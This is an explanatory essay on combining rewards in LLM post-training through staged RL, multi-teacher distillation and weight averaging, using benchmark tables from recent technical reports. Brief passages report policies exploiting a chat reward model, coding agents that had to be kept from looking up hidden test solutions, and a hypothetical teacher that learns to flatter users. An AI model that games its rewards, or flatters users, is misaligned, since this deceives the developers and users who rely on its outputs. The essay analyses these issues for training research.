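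These methods do not make the rewards accurate. NVIDIA reports in *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026) that larger policies increasingly exploited weaknesses in its chat reward model, so it trained a larger reward model. For software engineering tasks, where hidden tests determine the reward, NVIDIA deleted later commits from each repository and blocked downloads to stop the agent from looking up the solution.

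A domain's share of the prompts can also differ from its effective weight in the loss. *Branch and Consolidate* (Liang, Qu and colleagues, 2026) uses six domains whose average responses range from 1,100 to 5,500 tokens. With equal numbers of prompts, averaging the loss over all tokens would give general reasoning 30% of the weight and perception 6%. The paper instead averages within each domain first, which gives every domain the same weight.

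### Training in stages

Another way to keep rewards apart is to use them at different times. *Ministral 3* (2026) describes reinforcement learning on mathematics, code and visual reasoning, followed by a general stage whose reward is the fraction of rubric items a response satisfies. The second stage improved chat and instruction following, and it maintained and sometimes improved performance on the earlier tasks.

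Developers who train in stages don't need an exchange rate between rewards from different stages, and they can change the objectives from one stage to the next. But they are assuming that later training preserves earlier gains. If it doesn't, the length of the last stage acts as a weight on that stage's objective. For example, suppose training minimises the loss $\tfrac12(x-1)^2$ until $x = 1$, then switches to $\tfrac12(x+1)^2$ with a step size of 0.1. After seven steps, $x$ is about −0.04, close to the value of 0 that equal weights would give. After 50 steps, it is about −0.99, and the gain on the first loss is gone.

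The evidence on forgetting is mixed. DeepSeek merged its training stages for V3.2 to avoid forgetting. NVIDIA also dropped separate stages for different tasks (*NVIDIA Nemotron 3*, 2025), and found with Nemotron 3 Super that training on a single environment caused severe regressions elsewhere. However, *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025) still places reinforcement learning from human feedback after the joint stage.

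In *MOPD*, Ma, Wei and colleagues (2026) tested sequential training on Qwen3-30B-A3B, with instruction following first, then mathematics, then software engineering. The final model kept 98% of a specialist model's gain in instruction following but only 57% in mathematics, where accuracy fell during the last stage. Forgetting can't fully explain these shortfalls, because software engineering was trained last and still reached only 78% of the specialist's gain.

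### Several teachers and one student

NVIDIA found that when it trained on all environments at once, adding more left each with fewer samples per batch. This weakened the signal from each domain and made the domains harder to balance. With Nemotron 3 Ultra's batches of 512 prompts, 21 equally represented environments would get about 24 prompts each.

Many developers now train specialists separately and distil them into one model, which means training a student to imitate its teachers' output probabilities. For V3.2, DeepSeek had the specialists write training data. For V4, it replaced the mixed reinforcement learning stage with on-policy distillation, in which the student learns from its own responses. Ma and colleagues, whose method Xiaomi used for MiMo-V2-Flash, describe the process as follows:

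1. Developers fine-tune a base model on examples from every domain.
2. They make one copy for each domain and train it with that domain's rewards. These copies are the teachers, and they don't change afterwards.
3. The student starts from the model in step 1 and writes a response to a prompt from the mixed dataset.
4. The software sends the response to the teacher for that prompt's domain. The teacher doesn't write anything, but computes how likely it would have been to choose each token.
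5. Training makes a token more likely if the teacher gives it a higher probability than the student does, and less likely if the teacher gives it a lower one.

In the simplest version, the advantage of token $y_t$ is

$$A_t = \log \pi_{\text{teacher}}(y_t \mid x, y_{<t}) - \log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t}),$$

where $y_{<t}$ stands for the tokens before it. If the student gives a token a probability of 0.2 and the teacher gives it 0.4, the advantage is 0.69. If the teacher gives it 0.05, the advantage is −1.39. Each token gets its own signal, so a 500-token response no longer spreads one reward over 500 choices. On average, the update lowers the KL divergence from the student to the teacher at each position. It ignores how a token affects the divergence at later positions.

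Developers disagree about how much of the teacher's distribution to use. DeepSeek compares probabilities over the whole vocabulary because it considers the single-token estimate too noisy and unstable. NVIDIA found that matching more of the distribution did not improve results and worsened them on some tool-use tasks.

The final distillation stage meets several of the classical assumptions. Each objective is a known loss with its own prompts and a minimum of zero, and training can compute it exactly at any given position. Recipes such as *Motif 3* (2026) also turn off the task rewards during this stage, so they don't have to add rewards in different units. Xiaomi's default keeps a task reward alongside the teacher's signal, which still requires choosing a weight.

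Training a student on several teachers still assumes that the rewards used to train those teachers were accurate. If one teacher learned to flatter users because its reward model scored flattery highly, a student that imitates it well will presumably flatter them too.

### What the student loses

Ma and colleagues compared several ways of combining three domains, all starting from the same fine-tuned model. The table gives the share of each specialist's improvement that the combined model achieved, calculated from their benchmark scores:

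| Method | Mathematics | Instruction following | Software engineering | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning on all domains together | 89% | 91% | 84% | 88% |
| One domain after another | 57% | 98% | 78% | 78% |
| Fine-tuning on the specialists' responses | 81% | 101% | 65% | 82% |
| Averaged weights | 40% | 33% | 25% | 33% |
| Task arithmetic | 72% | 100% | 84% | 86% |
| Multi-teacher distillation | 91% | 95% | 95% | 94% |

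Distillation has the highest mean score, but more than half of its lead over joint reinforcement learning comes from the software engineering test, where it solved eight more of the 500 problems in a single run. Compared with the specialists, the distilled model scored 3.3 points lower on one mathematics competition, 1.7 higher on another, and 0.5 to 1.7 lower on the other benchmarks. Ma and colleagues also call distillation more sample-efficient, but their comparison leaves out the 150,000 to 175,000 sequences used to train each specialist.

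Larger models show bigger losses on some tasks:

| Model and benchmark | Before distillation | After | Best teacher |
|---|---|---|---|
| MiMo-V2-Flash, HMMT (mathematics) | 76.9 | 84.4 | 82.6 |
| MiMo-V2-Flash, BrowseComp (web research) | 42.5 | 45.4 | 51.7 |
| MiMo-V2-Flash, creative writing | 90.1 | 86.2 | 90.1 |
| Nemotron 3 Ultra, Terminal Bench 2.0 | 44.5 | 54.0 | 50.0 |
| Nemotron 3 Ultra, BrowseComp | 31.0 | 44.4 | 51.0 |
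| Nemotron 3 Ultra, HLE (expert-level questions) | 25.6 | 26.7 | 32.1 |

Xiaomi's own results contradict its claim that its method combines specialised capabilities "without the traditional trade-offs". The creative writing score fell by 3.9 points, even though the teacher for creative writing was the student's own starting checkpoint. Ma and colleagues' later table for the same model omits both creative writing and BrowseComp.

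NVIDIA attributes the weak result on HLE to the teacher having learned from data the student never saw. The student rarely produces the reasoning that the teacher would reward, so the teacher has little useful to score. The rarely sampled locksmith response posed the same problem. Briefly fine-tuning the student on data like the teachers' before distillation raised the score on office tasks from 35.3 to 46.7, but hardly helped on HLE.

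A stronger teacher can make the student worse. When Ma and colleagues replaced the mathematics specialist with the much larger Qwen3-235B-A22B, the student's average mathematics accuracy ended slightly below its starting level. With a version of the loss that uses the teacher's 64 most likely tokens, accuracy fell below 1%.

### Averaging the weights

Developers can also merge specialists without further training. In rewarded soups, they train one model per reward from a common starting point and then average the parameters:

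$$\theta(w) = \sum_i w_i\, \theta_i, \qquad w_i \ge 0, \quad \sum_i w_i = 1.$$

They can choose the weights $w_i$ after training, and each specialist needs only its own gradient. But averaging works only if the models between the specialists are also good. If the losses are quadratic with the same curvature, the average is exactly the model that minimises the weighted sum of the losses. Otherwise it may be much worse. Take

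$$f_1 = \tfrac12\big(9(x-1)^2 + y^2\big), \qquad f_2 = \tfrac12\big(x^2 + 9(y-1)^2\big).$$

The specialists are at (1, 0) and (0, 1), and their average, (0.5, 0.5), has a loss of 1.25 on each objective. Training on the equally weighted sum reaches (0.9, 0.9), where each loss is 0.45.

Gupta, Sullivan and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Multi-Objective Preference Alignment with Online DPO*, compared rewarded soups with a single policy that reads the desired weights in its prompt and trains on many weightings. They used Google's PaLM 2 models, with helpfulness and harmlessness as one pair of rewards. At 11 weightings, the single policy gave better trade-offs than rewarded soups. Averaging specialist models trained with an online version of DPO gave the widest range of trade-offs, but the compromises were worse. Gupta and colleagues attribute this to each specialist doing poorly on the reward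 it wasn't trained on.

In Ma and colleagues' experiment, averaging the specialists' weights kept only a third of their gains. Task arithmetic did much better. It adds up the changes each specialist made to the starting weights and multiplies the total by a chosen coefficient. Averaging three specialists is the same as task arithmetic with a coefficient of one third, so it shrinks each specialist's change by two thirds. A larger coefficient probably explains much of the difference.

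Liang and colleagues, at the video company Kuaishou, merged six specialists that had moved further from their common starting model:

| Capability | Start | Specialist | Averaged weights | Plain distillation | Full recipe, first stage | Full recipe, final |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction following | 71.7 | 75.7 | 73.0 | 73.4 | 75.5 | 75.6 |
| Perception | 59.3 | 61.6 | 60.1 | 60.7 | 62.2 | 62.9 |
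| Business tasks with tools | 72.9 | 74.6 | 71.9 | 69.3 | 74.4 | 74.3 |
| Business understanding | 76.9 | 81.3 | 80.2 | 81.5 | 81.7 | 80.9 |
| General reasoning | 75.3 | 79.2 | 74.4 | 75.9 | 76.8 | 78.9 |
| Domain reasoning | 64.5 | 69.6 | 66.1 | 66.3 | 69.7 | 68.8 |

Averaging the specialists recovered 24% of their mean gain and left two capabilities worse than before. Plain distillation recovered 30%, and the full recipe recovered 97%. These percentages magnify small differences, because the specialists were only 3.6 points better than the starting model on average. Most of the benchmarks are also internal. The full recipe starts distillation from the averaged model because its token choices are closer to the teachers'. *Strong Starts, Simple Recipes* (2026) uses merging for the same purpose.

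### Where the trade-off goes

If a student could match every teacher on that teacher's prompts, all the losses would be zero and the weights on the losses wouldn't matter. Ma and colleagues' student came fairly close, so some of the apparent trade-off in joint training may have been interference that better training can remove.

But developers still have to decide which teacher handles which prompt. DeepSeek writes its objective as $\sum_i w_i\, \mathrm{KL}[\pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi_i]$, where $\pi_i$ is an expert and $w_i$ reflects its importance. If every expert scored the same prompt and the weights added up to one, the best student would be

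$$\pi(y \mid x) \;\propto\; \prod_i \pi_i(y \mid x)^{w_i}.$$

Suppose a helpfulness expert explains how to open a locked front door 90% of the time, and a safety expert does so 10% of the time. A student trained on both with equal weights complies 50% of the time. If the helpfulness expert's weight is 0.8 and the safety expert's is 0.2, the student complies 79% of the time. DeepSeek intends each expert to teach the tasks it is relevant to, and the *Solar Open 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes twelve specialists with one teacher per prompt. With only one of the two experts as teacher, the student complies 90% or 10% of the time, so when helpfulness and safety conflict, the developer's rule for assigning prompts to experts decides which one wins.

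Developers also set priorities through the data mix. In *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026), NVIDIA gives the alignment teacher 30% of the distillation data and three vision and video teachers 20% each. The other 10% goes to a frozen copy of the starting model, to limit unwanted changes in areas that no specialist covers. In Liang and colleagues' tests, rebalancing the domains with another group's method raised the share of the specialists' gain that plain distillation achieved from 30% to 69%.

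Choosing a checkpoint also involves a trade-off. The second stage of Liang and colleagues' recipe raised general reasoning by 2.1 points but lowered business understanding by 0.8 and domain reasoning by 0.9. The average improved, but a developer who cared most about business understanding would have kept the earlier checkpoint.

Training a single specialist also involves trade-offs. NVIDIA's teacher for instruction following and factuality receives a reward for declining to answer when it is uncertain, and NVIDIA adjusted that reward during training to balance accuracy against false answers. This is adaptive weighting, though NVIDIA doesn't give the rule it used.

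### Does anyone use MGDA?

The post-training descriptions in *DeepSeek-V3.2*, *DeepSeek-V4*, the *MiMo-V2-Flash Technical Report* and *Nemotron 3 Ultra* mention no use of MGDA, PCGrad, CAGrad or any similar method in the main run. Neither Ma and colleagues nor Liang and colleagues include one as a baseline. This check covered only a few documents and left out the reports on GLM, Kimi, Qwen, Tulu and OLMo. Developers may also use methods that they don't publish.

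The developers don't say why they don't use such methods. Memory may be the obstacle, since storing ten gradients for MiMo-V2-Flash's 309 billion parameters would take about 6.2 terabytes at two bytes per number. Extra backward passes are probably not the reason, because each response belongs to one domain and so multi-teacher distillation wouldn't need any. Ma and colleagues also emphasise a practical advantage of separate specialists that no gradient method offers: if one specialist's training fails, its team can restart it without disturbing the others.
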